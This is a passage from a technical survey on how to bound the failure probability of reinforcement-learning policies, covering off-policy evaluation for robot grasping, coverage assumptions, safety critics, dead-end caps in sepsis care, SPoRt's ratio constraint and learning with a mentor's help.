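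This is a sensible way to use an imperfect estimate, but it does not give an upper bound on the probability of failure. The statistical model assumes that the errors in the offline estimates average to zero. If the estimates were too high for every policy, the method could still select the best policy but would overestimate its value.

### Other recent comparisons on robots

Correlation remains the usual test for robot evaluators. *WorldEval* (2025) uses the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points fit a straight line, and the *mean maximum rank violation*. The second measure takes, for each policy, the largest difference in real success between it and any policy that the evaluator wrongly ranks above or below it, and averages these differences. Misranking two nearly equal policies therefore adds little to this average.

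In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a learned video model reached a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and a rank violation of 0.002 over six general-purpose robot policies, each judged on the same 90 sessions. SoftOPC's rank violation on the 15 grasping models, calculated from the published values, is about 0.04 (four percentage points), mostly because it swapped the order of the two worst models. The tasks and policies differ too much to compare the two methods directly.

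Simpler scores have done badly. *Physical AI* cites a comparison of six versions of a robot policy, which scored each version by how accurately it predicted logged actions, measured as negative squared error. This score had an average correlation of only 0.308 with real success, compared with 0.924 for a simulator built to look like the real scene.

*From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) reports tests of 67 offline metrics against real trials of a robot hand. None was reliable for comparing policies that used ordinary camera images with policies that used three-dimensional point clouds. Five correlated with success at inserting a part, at between −0.70 and −0.80, but only among 21 versions of one type of policy. All five measured much the same thing, the smoothness of the predicted movements. No metric tracked success at picking the part up, plausibly because a grasp fails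 at the moment of contact, which replaying old observations cannot reproduce.

OPC was not designed for those policies, but the same caution applies to it, because a correlation measured within one family of models may disappear when the comparison includes another family.

### Turning a correlation into a limit on failure

An engineer could try to calibrate SoftOPC by running some policies, fitting a line from score to success rate, and using the line to predict the next policy's success rate. As a rough test, a line fitted to the 15 real models has a typical error of about seven percentage points. For a new model with a score of 0.16, it predicts 88% success, but the standard 95% prediction interval extends down to about 72%. The engineer could therefore rule out only failure rates above about 28%, and even that assumes that the new model resembles the 15 old ones and that the errors are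 normally distributed.

The line fits better for the eight models trained on real grasps, where it is never off by much more than four points. That might justify a tighter limit for another model trained the same way, but not for a different kind of model. Eight models are also too few to show how large the rare errors are.

Selecting a policy by its score makes this problem worse, because the highest-scoring of a thousand policies is likely to be one whose score overstates how good it is. A safety limit has to hold for that policy, so a correlation over all thousand, which describes the typical policy, is not enough.

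The calibration also took 15 × 714 = 10,710 real grasps. Testing the chosen model directly with 714 grasps would give a margin of five percentage points, and the interval from the calibration is much wider than that. SoftOPC can save trials by showing which policies are worth testing, but the upper bound on the probability of failure would still have to come from those tests.

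## When the logged data differ from what the policy would do

Theorem 1 depends on the policy's error rate for the actions it would pick in the states it would reach without a mistake. OPC, SoftOPC and the cautious count of unlabelled pairs all use states and actions from another policy. Irpan and colleagues assume that the error rate on logged pairs tracks the error rate in the theorem. They admit that this is a strong assumption, but consider it reasonable when the log is broad, for example because a fairly random policy produced it.

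Their experiments support the assumption for ranking policies. They are not enough to justify an upper bound on the probability of failure, because the log may not contain the policy's worst actions.

### A fatal action that the log does not contain

An example task has one state, one step and three ways to grip a mug. Gripping the body always succeeds, while gripping the rim or the handle always fails. The log contains 50 body grips, 50 rim grips and no handle grips. The Q-function assigns 0.8 to the body, 0.1 to the rim and 0.9 to the handle.

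Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.8 accepts every success in the log and rejects every failure. OPC is therefore 0.5, the highest possible value when half the pairs are unlabelled, and the cautious count is zero. But the policy takes the action with the highest score, so it grips the handle and fails every time, which makes its ε 1.

If the Q-value for the handle were 0.7 instead, the policy would always succeed. OPC and SoftOPC would not change, because neither uses the Q-values of actions that are not in the log.

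The old policy would have produced the same log whether handle grips succeed or fail. No score calculated from the log alone can distinguish these cases, so the evaluator needs either data on handle grips or an assumption about them.

A broader log would expose the problem. If each grip made up a third of the log, the Q-function that prefers the handle would have an OPC of 1/3, and one that scored the handle below the body would have 2/3. But the narrow log is a realistic worry, because argmax policies often favour actions that were rare in the training data.

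### A bound that depends on coverage

We can derive a real bound on ε in a few steps if the log contains enough of the actions the policy would take, though Irpan and colleagues do not give one.

Let μ(s, a) be the share of the pair (s, a) among the pairs that the logging process produces. Let d(s, a) be its share among the pairs that the new policy would produce, averaged over the T steps and counting, at each step, only episodes in which success is still possible. By definition, ε is the sum of d(s, a) over all catastrophic pairs. The *coverage coefficient* C is the largest value of d(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all pairs. For example, if a certain gripper tilt occurs in 5% of the new policy's pairs and 1% of the logged pairs, C is at least 5.

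Suppose also that the policy only picks actions with a score above b. Then

ε = d(catastrophic and accepted) ≤ C · μ(catastrophic and accepted) ≤ C · μ(unlabelled and accepted).

The equality holds because the policy never picks a rejected action. The first inequality follows from the definition of C, and Jiang and Xie use a general version of it to turn a bound on error under one distribution into a bound under another. The last step holds because a catastrophic pair cannot come from a successful episode.

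With T = 20, C = 5 and a share of 0.001, ε is at most 0.005. If chance plays no part (c = 0) and every episode starts in a feasible state, the policy fails at most 10% of the time, and the probability that it ever takes a catastrophic action is also at most 10%.

If the policy sometimes picks an action that scores b or less, the bound on ε has to include how often it does so. The robot can detect these cases while it runs, because it already computes the scores. It could stop and ask a person for help whenever no action scores above b.

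The harder problem is that, in general, nobody can calculate C from the log. As Jiang and Xie note, C depends on which states the new policy would reach, which in turn depends on how the environment would respond to it. The value of 5 in the example is an assumption. With a share of 0.001 and 20 steps, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 0.02 × C. That is 10% if C is 5, but 100%, and therefore useless, if C is 50.

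The likely size of C depends on the task. In the earlier task with one state and two actions, the old policy flips a coin and the new one always takes the same action. The new policy takes that action twice as often as the old policy, so C is 2 however long the task lasts, even though the importance weight for a matching 20-step episode is about a million. In a binary tree with T choices, by contrast, every history leads to a different state. If the old policy turns at random, a policy that always takes the same path has C = 2ᵀ, also about a million for 20 choices. Jiang and Xie note that no log can avoid this for every policy in a complete tree, because there are as many policies to cover as there are paths. Counting pairs instead of whole episodes therefore helps only when different histories lead to the same states.

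### Sampling error in whole episodes

The bound uses the long-run share of accepted unlabelled pairs, which a finite log can only estimate. With T = 20 and C = 5, the bound multiplies any error in that estimate by 100.

A robot that takes a poor grip on a bottle at step 8 may keep that grip until step 20, adding 13 accepted unlabelled pairs to the count from one event. Jiang and Xie treat logged steps as independent to simplify their theory, and acknowledge that data from whole episodes require a more careful argument. If all episodes have the same length, the evaluator can again treat each episode's share as one observation.

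With 4,000 episodes, however, multiplying the Hoeffding margin of about 0.02 by 100 gives about 2, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Treating the 80,000 steps as if they were independent would reduce the 0.02 to about 0.004, but the stated confidence would be false.

The *empirical Bernstein inequality* works better for rare events, because its margin shrinks when the observations vary little. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, build their own method on it. For n observations between 0 and 1 with sample variance V, the true mean exceeds the observed mean by at most

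√(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

with probability at least 1 − δ. If the observed share is 0.001, the 95% limit on failure is at most about 45% with 4,000 episodes and 15% with 60,000, again assuming that C is 5 and c is 0.

These calculations require the Q-function and the threshold to be fixed. The evaluator has to keep the episodes out of the Q-function's training data, since a network can learn to give low scores to the particular failures it has seen.

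### Exact choices from a continuous range

For a deterministic policy with continuous actions, C is infinite. Suppose the logged gripper positions are spread evenly over 10 centimetres, and in a given state the new policy always moves the gripper to exactly 3 centimetres. As with importance weights, a logged action has zero probability of matching that choice exactly, so adding more episodes does not help.

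To get a finite C, we can assume that nearby actions have the same label and that the Q-function accepts or rejects them together. If this holds within each one-centimetre interval, we can compare intervals instead of exact positions. The new policy always chooses a position in the interval around 3 centimetres, and 10% of the logged actions fall in that interval, so C is 10.

The grasping robot's gripper moves in three directions and also rotates. If each of these four dimensions is divided into ten intervals and the log spreads its actions evenly across them, C would be 10,000. To limit failure to 10% over 20 steps, the share of accepted unlabelled pairs would have to be at most one in two million. A log that concentrates on sensible grasps may cover the new policy much better, but the evaluator would have to show that it does.

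Another option is to add a little random noise to the new policy's actions, which can make C finite without any assumption about nearby actions. The bound then applies to the noisy policy, so the robot has to run that policy, even if the noise causes mistakes.

### Making the log resemble the policy

An evaluator can try to correct the log instead of assuming a value for C. The simplest way is to keep only the pairs where the logged action matches the new policy's choice. Irpan and colleagues considered this but rejected it because too few pairs may remain. If the old policy chose evenly among ten actions, only about 8,000 of 80,000 pairs would remain. With continuous actions, no pairs would match exactly.

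Matching also corrects only the actions, not the states. If the old policy always approached a mug from the left, the log contains no views from the right, and discarding pairs cannot add them. The remaining pairs also overrepresent states where the two policies tend to agree, which may well be the easy ones.

Weighting keeps more of the data. Sondhi, Arbour and Dimmery (2020), in *Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation in General Action Spaces*, estimate the weights with a classifier. This classifier does not separate feasible actions from catastrophic ones, as a Q-function does in OPC. It separates the old policy's actions from the new policy's:

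1. For every logged state, record the logged action with the label 0 and the action that the new policy would take with the label 1.
2. Train a classifier to predict the probability p that a state and action have the label 1.
3. Give each logged pair the weight p/(1 − p).

If the classifier gives a gripper-closing action a 0.75 probability of coming from the new policy, the weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. That is the correct ratio when the new policy closes the gripper 60% of the time and the old one 20%.

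The method needs only examples of each policy's actions, so it works even when nobody recorded the old policy's probabilities. Sondhi and colleagues also show that the errors in the weights put an upper bound on the bias and variance of the final estimate, and that training the classifier well reduces those errors. An engineer can therefore tune the classifier with cross-validation, which tests it on data held out from training.

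Their theory covers tasks with a single decision, such as choosing an advertisement or a treatment. Both sets of examples use the same logged states, so the weights correct only the choice of action. Multiplying 20 of these weights to cover a 20-step grasp would bring back the exponential growth of ordinary importance sampling. The theory also assumes that the true ratio between the policies is finite. It shows that the estimate approaches the right answer as the data grow, which is weaker than a confidence bound for a particular log.

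*Marginalised importance sampling* also corrects the states, by giving each logged pair the weight w(s, a) = d(s, a)/μ(s, a). If the log covers every pair that the policy would produce, the earlier derivation then gives

ε ≤ average over logged pairs of [w(s, a) if the pair is unlabelled and accepted, 0 otherwise].

This can be much tighter than using the largest ratio for every pair. If C is 5 but the accepted unlabelled pairs have an average weight of 1.5, the bound on ε falls from 0.005 to 0.0015, and the bound on the probability of failure over 20 steps falls from 10% to 3%.

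The evaluator has to learn these weights, since they depend on states that the new policy has not yet visited. Jiang and Xie describe how to estimate a policy's return without finding the exact weights. Their method uses *Bellman error*, the difference between a Q-value and the sum of the reward and the Q-value expected at the next step. A Q-function's error in predicting the policy's return depends on its average Bellman error over the state-action pairs that the policy visits. A correctly weighted average over the log gives the same quantity.

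The method therefore looks for a Q-function whose weighted average Bellman error is close to zero under every weighting in a chosen set. With enough data, the estimate is accurate if that set includes the true weights and the chosen set of candidate Q-functions includes the true one. If the true weights are missing, a Q-function can have near-zero average error under every weighting in the set and still give a wrong estimate of how often the policy succeeds.

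### High-confidence off-policy evaluation

Weighting whole episodes avoids having to learn a weight for each state. Thomas and colleagues use these episode weights to calculate a lower confidence bound on a policy's return, and they note that their results still hold when the policy acts on incomplete observations.

When the reward is 0 or 1, each failed episode contributes 0 and each successful one contributes its importance weight. The average of these contributions is the ordinary importance-sampling estimate of the success rate. Standard inequalities give loose bounds on the success rate because they depend on the largest possible contribution, even if it never occurs.

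Thomas and colleagues deal with this by replacing every contribution above a threshold k with k. This can only lower the true average, so a lower bound on the reduced average is also a lower bound on the success rate. If Y is the reduced contribution, with sample mean Ȳ and sample variance V over n episodes, then with probability at least 1 − δ

R(π) ≥ Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7k ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

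A low threshold discards too much of the estimate, while a high one makes the last term large. The researchers use a twentieth of the data to choose k and the rest to calculate the bound, since using the same data for both would invalidate the guarantee.

They tested the method on a simplified version of mountain car, a simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The task lasted 20 steps, and the log contained 100,000 episodes from a policy related to the new one. The average weighted return was 0.191, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest contribution in the log was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion.

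| Method | 95% lower bound on the return |
|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality, which uses the whole distribution of the data | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality without a threshold | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |

A lower bound on the success rate gives an upper bound on the share of episodes with a catastrophic action, because every such episode fails. If the lower bound on R(π) is 0.95, the policy takes a catastrophic action in at most 5% of episodes, with the same confidence. This requires no class prior, no threshold on the Q-function and no value for c. If the mountain-car return had been a success rate, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 84.6%, close to the estimated failure rate of 80.9%.

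The calculation has to start from successes, because weighting the failures and cutting off their largest contributions would underestimate the failure rate and could make an unsafe policy look safe. Starting from successes also gives a safe answer when the log lacks actions that the new policy would take. In the mug task, every logged success has a weight of zero under the policy that grips the handle, so the lower bound on success is zero and the upper limit on failure is 100%. Thomas and colleagues show that their bound remains valid when the old policy never takes an action that the new one prefers.

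A valid bound is easier to obtain than a useful one. Suppose the new policy always succeeds in the one-state task with 20 coin flips. The formula would typically need nearly a billion logged episodes to show that the policy succeeds at least 90% of the time. *Bootstrapping with Models* concludes that tight bounds require too much data for the exact method to be usable in robotics.

The method also needs the old policy's action probabilities. Websites can record these and add some random choices to make later evaluation easier. Thomas and colleagues developed the method with digital marketing in mind, where the log may contain hundreds of thousands of visitors. The method can't be used for the grasping robot, because the robot's action probabilities are unknown and its choices are exact and continuous.

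Where the method does work, it can also guard against choosing a bad policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, presents an algorithm for this. The user sets a minimum performance and a confidence level, and the algorithm limits the probability of returning a policy that falls below the minimum. Without such a safeguard, an engineer who calculates a 95% bound for each of a thousand policies should expect some of the bounds to be wrong. One remedy is to divide the allowed error of 0.05 by 1,000, which makes the limit hold for all the policies at once. The factor ln(2/δ) in the formula then rises from 3.7 to 10.6, a modest increase.

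### Assuming the worst where data are thin

Another response to missing data is *pessimism*, which means giving a policy the lowest value consistent with the log. Jiang and Xie describe a version that gives a lower bound on return and doesn't require knowing C. It starts with a set of candidate Q-functions and removes those whose Bellman error on the log is too large to be due to chance. It then predicts the new policy's return with each remaining candidate and takes the lowest prediction.

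In the logged data for the mug task, the body grip succeeds and the rim grip fails, but there are still candidates that give the handle any value between 0 and 1. The lowest prediction for the policy that grips the handle is therefore 0, which is correct.

The lower bound is valid, at the chosen confidence level, if the policy's true Q-function is among the candidates. Poor coverage then lowers the bound without making it false, which is the safest way for a method to fail. If the true Q-function is not among the candidates, the bound can be badly wrong. For example, if every candidate gave the handle the same value as the body, the lowest prediction would be 1, and the method would guarantee success for a policy that always fails.

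The method is also hard to apply to neural networks. Measuring Bellman error from a log requires a second function to correct for random variation in the next state, so the calculation must minimise over one function while maximising over another. Jiang and Xie report that practical versions replace parts of the algorithm with more familiar training steps, which loses the guarantee. Safety critics apply the same idea when they are trained to overestimate the chance of failure.

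A more common practice, which takes less compute, is to penalise a policy during training for departing from the old one, using the logarithm of the ratio between their action probabilities. Jiang and Xie consider this a weak constraint because the logarithm stays small even when the ratio is very large. A log-ratio of 7 at a single step corresponds to a ratio of about 1,100.

### Accuracy over long tasks

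Methods that estimate a Q-function for the new policy can avoid the exponential growth of whole-episode weights. For total rewards between 0 and 1, Jiang and Xie's error bound for one such method grows roughly like

T√(C ln(M/δ)/n),

where n is the number of independent logged pairs and M is the number of candidate Q-functions. (Their version uses discounted rewards, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of T.) If C stays the same, doubling the length of the task requires four times as much data, which is far better than the exponential growth of importance sampling.

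A safety limit still needs a lot of data. With T = 20, C = 5 and 80,000 pairs, the formula gives an error of about 0.16, even if we ignore the logarithm and set the unstated constant to 1. A policy with an estimated success rate of 98% might therefore fail 18% of the time.

The formula also requires *Bellman completeness*, which means that each exact update in fitted Q evaluation produces a Q-function that stays in the set of candidates. Engineers often respond to a poor fit by using a larger network, which enlarges this set and can make it violate the condition more badly.

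Without completeness, fitted Q evaluation can diverge even with unlimited data and a simple set of candidates that includes the true Q-function. Jiang and Xie cite a 2021 proof that no algorithm can guarantee an accurate estimate from a reasonable amount of data if all we know is that C is finite and the set contains the true Q-function.

It is also hard to tell from the log which Q-function is right. Even if one of two candidates is exactly correct, the standard methods need an additional set of functions for comparison to identify it. A newer method, BVFT, groups state-action pairs so that each candidate gives similar values to all the pairs in a group, then tests the candidates on those groups. It needs only one of the two candidates to be correct, but its coverage condition applies to a simplified task built from the groups and is harder to interpret than C.

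Recent theory has weakened the coverage requirement. Jiang and Xie show that if transitions between states have a simple structure that d features can describe, some distribution of logged data has a coverage coefficient of at most d times the number of actions for every policy under consideration. With five features and ten actions, the coefficient is at most 50, even if the number of states is huge. Real logs may have much worse coverage than this ideal distribution.

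If Q-values are exact weighted sums of known features, the log may need to cover only the average features of the pairs that the new policy visits, not the pairs themselves. The coverage measure can then be finite even when C is infinite. But the features may be wrong. In the mug task, if the features of a handle grip were halfway between those of a body grip and a rim grip, the coverage condition would hold, but the predicted success rate would be 50% for a policy that always fails.

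## Limiting a policy so that its chance of failure stays bounded

An engineer who cannot bound the risk of a trained policy can instead restrict the policy in a way that implies a bound. Some methods screen each action before the policy takes it. Others limit how far a new policy may differ from one whose failure rate is already known, or hand the decision to a person when the policy's uncertainty is high.

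### Screening actions with a safety critic

A *safety critic* is a learned function that estimates the probability of eventual failure after an action. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one from a binary signal I(s), which is 1 if the robot has fallen or dropped an object and 0 otherwise. The critic learns to satisfy

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q_safe(s′, a′)],

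where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. As in fitted Q evaluation, training carries the outcome back to earlier steps, but the discount factor γ can hide distant dangers. If γ is 0.9, an action that makes failure certain 20 steps later scores only 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

In the first phase of training, the robot practises where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator. In the second, it learns a riskier task while the critic restricts its actions. A critic trained on the robot's first random attempts would rate careful actions as dangerous because reckless ones followed them. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on episodes from a policy that the critic already restricts.

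The rule is to sample several actions from the policy, discard those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold τ, and choose among the rest. If none passes, the robot takes the one with the lowest estimate. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of failure then stays below τ throughout the second phase, on four assumptions:

- The critic is exact for every state and action that the robot has experienced.
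- Any action that can lead directly to a given failure state does so with a probability above τ.
- The practice data cover everything the robot meets later.
- Every state short of failure offers an action that can lead to another such state.

The second assumption rules out small risks altogether, but real robots run small risks all the time, and these can add up. Suppose a walking robot can take a shortcut with a 4% chance of a fall, and τ is 5%. If the robot took few shortcuts during training, the critic correctly scores one shortcut followed by normal walking at about 4%, so every shortcut is allowed. A new task that rewards shortcuts could lead the policy to take one at each of 20 steps, and it would then fall with probability 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. The fourth assumption fails for the braking car just before an unavoidable crash.

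Srinivasan and colleagues say they do not make these assumptions in their experiments, which were all in simulation. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, their robot fell in about 1% of the time while learning. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4, and fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as without the critic. A robot hand that had to rotate a cube dropped it less often than with any other method, but the unrestricted policy was better at the task. Lowering the threshold made the navigating robot more cautious, as one would hope. It crossed between the pits when the threshold was 0.2 but went the long way round the lava when it was 0.05.

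### Overestimating the risk on purpose

A critic that underestimates risk is more dangerous than one that overestimates it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore add a term to the training loss that pushes the estimates up for actions that the current policy favours and down for actions in the data:

loss = κ · (mean Q_C of logged actions − mean Q_C of the policy's actions) + ½ · (mean squared prediction error).

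Q_C is the critic's estimate of the probability of failure, and κ sets how strongly training pushes that estimate upward. This raises the estimated risk of actions that the policy assigns high probability to but has rarely tried. The critic overestimates risk only on average, so it can still underestimate the risk of a particular action.

The robot samples up to 100 actions, looking for one whose Q_C is at most (1 − γ)(χ − V̂), where χ is the failure rate the engineer will tolerate and V̂ is the rate observed in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, a tolerated rate of 3% and an observed rate of 1%, this threshold is 0.0002. The threshold is zero in the first round, because the algorithm starts with V̂ equal to χ, and negative whenever V̂ exceeds χ. Q_C is an estimated probability and can't be negative, so no action meets a negative threshold, and the robot takes the sampled action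 with the lowest Q_C.

Each training update must also keep the new policy close to the old one. The limit δ applies to their average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With a chosen level of confidence, the theorem then gives

P(new policy fails) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · A/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error in the old policy's failure rate. A is the largest average change in risk, in any state, from following the new policy's choice instead of the old one's. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates that change.

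At the settings that Bharadhwaj and colleagues used, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 2,800, because they can guarantee only that A is at most 2. Even if A were 0.001, the term would be 1.4, which is above 1 and so useless as a limit on a probability. They propose to cancel the term by making the critic overestimate more, which would require Δ to exceed 28. But Δ compares two changes in probability, each between −1 and 1, so it cannot exceed 2, and the largest possible overestimate lowers the bound by only 200. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound at those settings, and the case for the method has to rest on its experiments.

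Those experiments covered five simulated tasks, each run with four random seeds: two with a vehicle avoiding traps, two with a robot arm pushing a block, and one with a four-legged robot walking. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report failure rates up to 50% lower than with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. With the tolerance set to zero, the robots still failed quite often at first because the critic had not yet learned what was dangerous. The average failure rate dropped below the chosen tolerance after about 500 episodes.

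Performance was nearly the same at κ = 0.05, 0.5 and 5. That is reassuring for anyone tuning the method, but odd if deliberate overestimation keeps the robot safe. Giving the critic 1,000 hand-labelled examples before training substantially reduced failures in the simulated car task, the only one where Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried adding data.

### The dead-end cap

Fatemi and colleagues, in their study of sepsis, limit how often a policy may choose an action instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Their rule is

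π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a),

where −Q_D(s, a) is the probability of a bad ending if the policy takes the action and then behaves as well as possible. If an 80% risk of death would remain after a treatment even with the best later care, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

The proof splits this remaining risk into the probabilities that the patient dies at once, enters a dead-end (a state from which death is certain), or dies later for other reasons. The total is at least the sum of the first two. If that sum is at least λ, then 1 + Q_D is at most 1 − λ, and so is the probability of choosing the treatment. A treatment that makes death certain has λ = 1, so the policy can never choose it.

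The cap is much weaker for actions that are dangerous but not certain to be fatal. Let q = −Q_D. An action adds its probability times q to the risk, which is at most (1 − q)q under the cap. This limit is highest at q = ½, where the policy may take the action half the time and add 1/4 to the risk. A policy that faces an action with q = ½ at each of 20 steps, always with a perfectly safe alternative, can obey the cap and still fail with probability 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%.

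The total risk can be higher when several actions are risky. Two actions with q = ½ can take up all the probability between them, which gives a risk of ½. Suppose instead that there are 25 possible treatments, of which one is perfectly safe and the other 24 each carry a risk of 23/24. The cap lets the policy choose each of those 24 with probability 1/24. Since these probabilities add up to 1, a policy can obey the cap without ever using the safe treatment, and its patients die about 96% of the time. In other states, no policy can satisfy the cap. If there are only two actions and each has a risk of 0.8, their caps add up to 0.4, but their probabilities must add up to 1.

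Limiting how much each action adds to the lowest achievable risk would come closer to the aim of this kind of bound. By the identity that sums an episode's losses in success probability, if no action adds more than 0.001, the failure rate over 20 steps exceeds an optimal policy's by at most 0.02. This rule also requires correct values of Q_D, but unlike the cap, it limits the added risk over the whole episode.

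Fatemi and colleagues do consider what happens when Q_D is wrong. The cap keeps its guarantee if:

- every dead-end has the value −1;
- every other value is no higher than the value computed from the next states;
- no value is positive.

Estimates of the later consequences of non-fatal actions can be quite inaccurate without causing harm, so the problem is easier than finding the best treatment. If the estimated values of dead-ends have reached only −0.9, the policy may still choose, up to 10% of the time, a treatment that leads to certain death.

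The condition on the other values is the hard one for a neural network to meet. These networks often overestimate values, which here means underestimating the risk of death, and Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that overestimation breaks the condition. In a task small enough to store every value in a table, starting all values at −1 satisfies the condition, but then every treatment missing from the records looks fatal.

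They also object that Irpan and colleagues' bound can become negative, as it did for the noisy tree. The objection is fair, but the cap limits how often a policy makes a particular choice, so it does not replace a limit on how often episodes fail.

### Warnings in intensive care

Fatemi and colleagues tested their estimates on the sepsis records. They represented each patient by 44 measurements every four hours, and grouped the treatments into 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. One network summarised the patient's history, a second estimated Q_D, and a third estimated Q_R, the best achievable chance of recovery.

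Fatemi and colleagues raised a red flag when Q_D fell below −0.25 and Q_R below 0.75. To flag a patient's state, they used the median value over all 25 treatments, because the highest value might come from a treatment that rarely appeared in the records. These choices make a red flag a much weaker condition than a true dead-end, where every treatment has a Q_D of −1. They warn against reading the flags as exact dead-ends.

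The test set contained 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. Twenty-four hours before death, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Of the patients who died, 32.6% had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. A further analysis covered the hours around the first flag for 77 survivors and 74 patients who died. The estimates for both groups worsened sharply 4 to 8 hours before the flag, and the network rated several other treatments as safer than those the doctors chose.

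This is good evidence that the estimates track serious illness. It does not show that avoiding the flagged treatments would have saved anyone, because doctors treat patients more aggressively as they get worse. Fatemi and colleagues leave the question of causation to later work, and they did not test the method at another hospital or ask clinicians to judge its suggestions. No one treated patients under the cap, so the study provides no failure rate for a policy limited in this way.

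*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) replaces the average outcome in the cap with the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. This measure, the *conditional value at risk*, is never higher than the ordinary average, so the cap becomes stricter.

If death and survival are the only outcomes and the estimates are exact, it is easy to calculate how much stricter the rule is. For a treatment with a 4% risk of death, deaths make up 40% of the worst tenth of outcomes, so the cap falls from 96% to 60%. The most that one treatment can contribute to the risk at any step falls from 1/4 to 1/40. Any treatment with a risk of 10% or more has a cap of zero, so the total risk at any step stays below 10% however many treatments there are. But the rule forbids every treatment for a patient whose risk is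 at least 10% under all of them. This would probably happen often, since 836 of the 6,188 patients (13.5%) in the records that Killian and colleagues used died. The method makes more sense as a warning system, which is how they present it.

On those records, it gave warnings about 10 hours earlier on average than the 2021 method. The researchers used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well each method separated patients who died from those who survived. This area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

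| Version | Without a penalty on unfamiliar treatments | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Worst outcomes | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Either change alone gives most of the improvement, and using both adds little. The penalty is a form of the pessimism that Bharadhwaj and colleagues built into their critic, so much of the benefit may come just from distrusting value estimates that the data do not support. The earlier warnings also came for patients who survived. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments, and their method handles only a fixed list of actions.

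### Staying close to a policy with a known failure rate

The methods so far depend on a learned estimate of danger. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, avoid this by starting from a base policy that is already fairly safe, with a bound B on its failure rate that comes from its own trial runs. A new policy may then make any action at most α times as likely as the base policy does:

π_new(a|s) ≤ α · π_base(a|s) for every state and action.

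If an episode has T steps, the new policy fails with probability at most B · αᵀ.

The proof starts from the probability of a sequence of states and actions, which is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The response probabilities are the same for both policies, and each choice is at most α times as likely under the new one, so the whole sequence is at most αᵀ times as likely. Adding up the probabilities of all sequences that end in failure gives the bound. The bound can be applied without knowing how the environment works or which actions are dangerous. It assumes that the environment and the starting states stay the same. Cloete and colleagues also prove a version for changed conditions, with extra factors that limit how much more likely any starting state or response can become.

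These per-step ratios are the ones that make importance sampling so unreliable, but here the engineer controls them. They still multiply. If B is 0.001 and the policy may use a factor of 1.1 at each of 50 steps, the bound is 0.001 × 1.1⁵⁰, or about 0.12. To keep the bound at 0.01, the factor has to shrink as episodes get longer:

| Steps in an episode | Largest α that keeps the bound at 0.01 when B = 0.001 |
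|---|---|
| 20 | 1.122 |
| 50 | 1.047 |
| 500 | 1.005 |

Such factors leave little room for improvement. With α = 1.1, an action that the base policy takes 10% of the time can rise to 11%, and an action it never takes stays forbidden. For continuous actions, Cloete and colleagues assume that both policies sample from normal distributions. For a one-dimensional action and α = 1.1, the new mean can differ from the base mean by only about 9% of the base standard deviation. The new distribution also has to be slightly narrower, because if two normal distributions have equal widths but different means, the ratio of their densities grows without limit in the tails.

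The training algorithm enforces the limit by replacing each choice distribution with the closest one that satisfies it, which requires solving a small optimisation problem at every step. The robot runs only the corrected policy, so the bound also holds during training, when the safety-critic methods fail most.

Cloete and colleagues tested SPoRt on a task in which the program had to reach a goal within a time limit while avoiding unsafe regions. As expected, tightening the safety limit reduced performance. They also compared the bound calculated in advance with bounds calculated afterwards from observed failures. They say the advance bound may be very conservative for long episodes and recommend it mainly for short ones.

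### Asking a mentor

A program can also hand over the decisions it is unsure about. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that receives a new input in each round and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the goal is to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The learner can apply what the mentor said about one input to similar inputs.

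Their first result is that, in general, any algorithm must either keep asking for help in a fixed share of rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. For example, suppose every round presents a new situation with two actions, one safe and one with a 1% chance of catastrophe, and earlier answers don't help identify the safe one. A learner that guesses runs an average risk of 0.5% per round. After 1,000 rounds without help, its chance of having avoided catastrophe is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%.

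The second result is positive. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard theory of online learning, where mistakes are not fatal, there is an algorithm that asks the mentor in a share of rounds that approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Its *regret*, the amount by which its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls short of the mentor's, also approaches zero.

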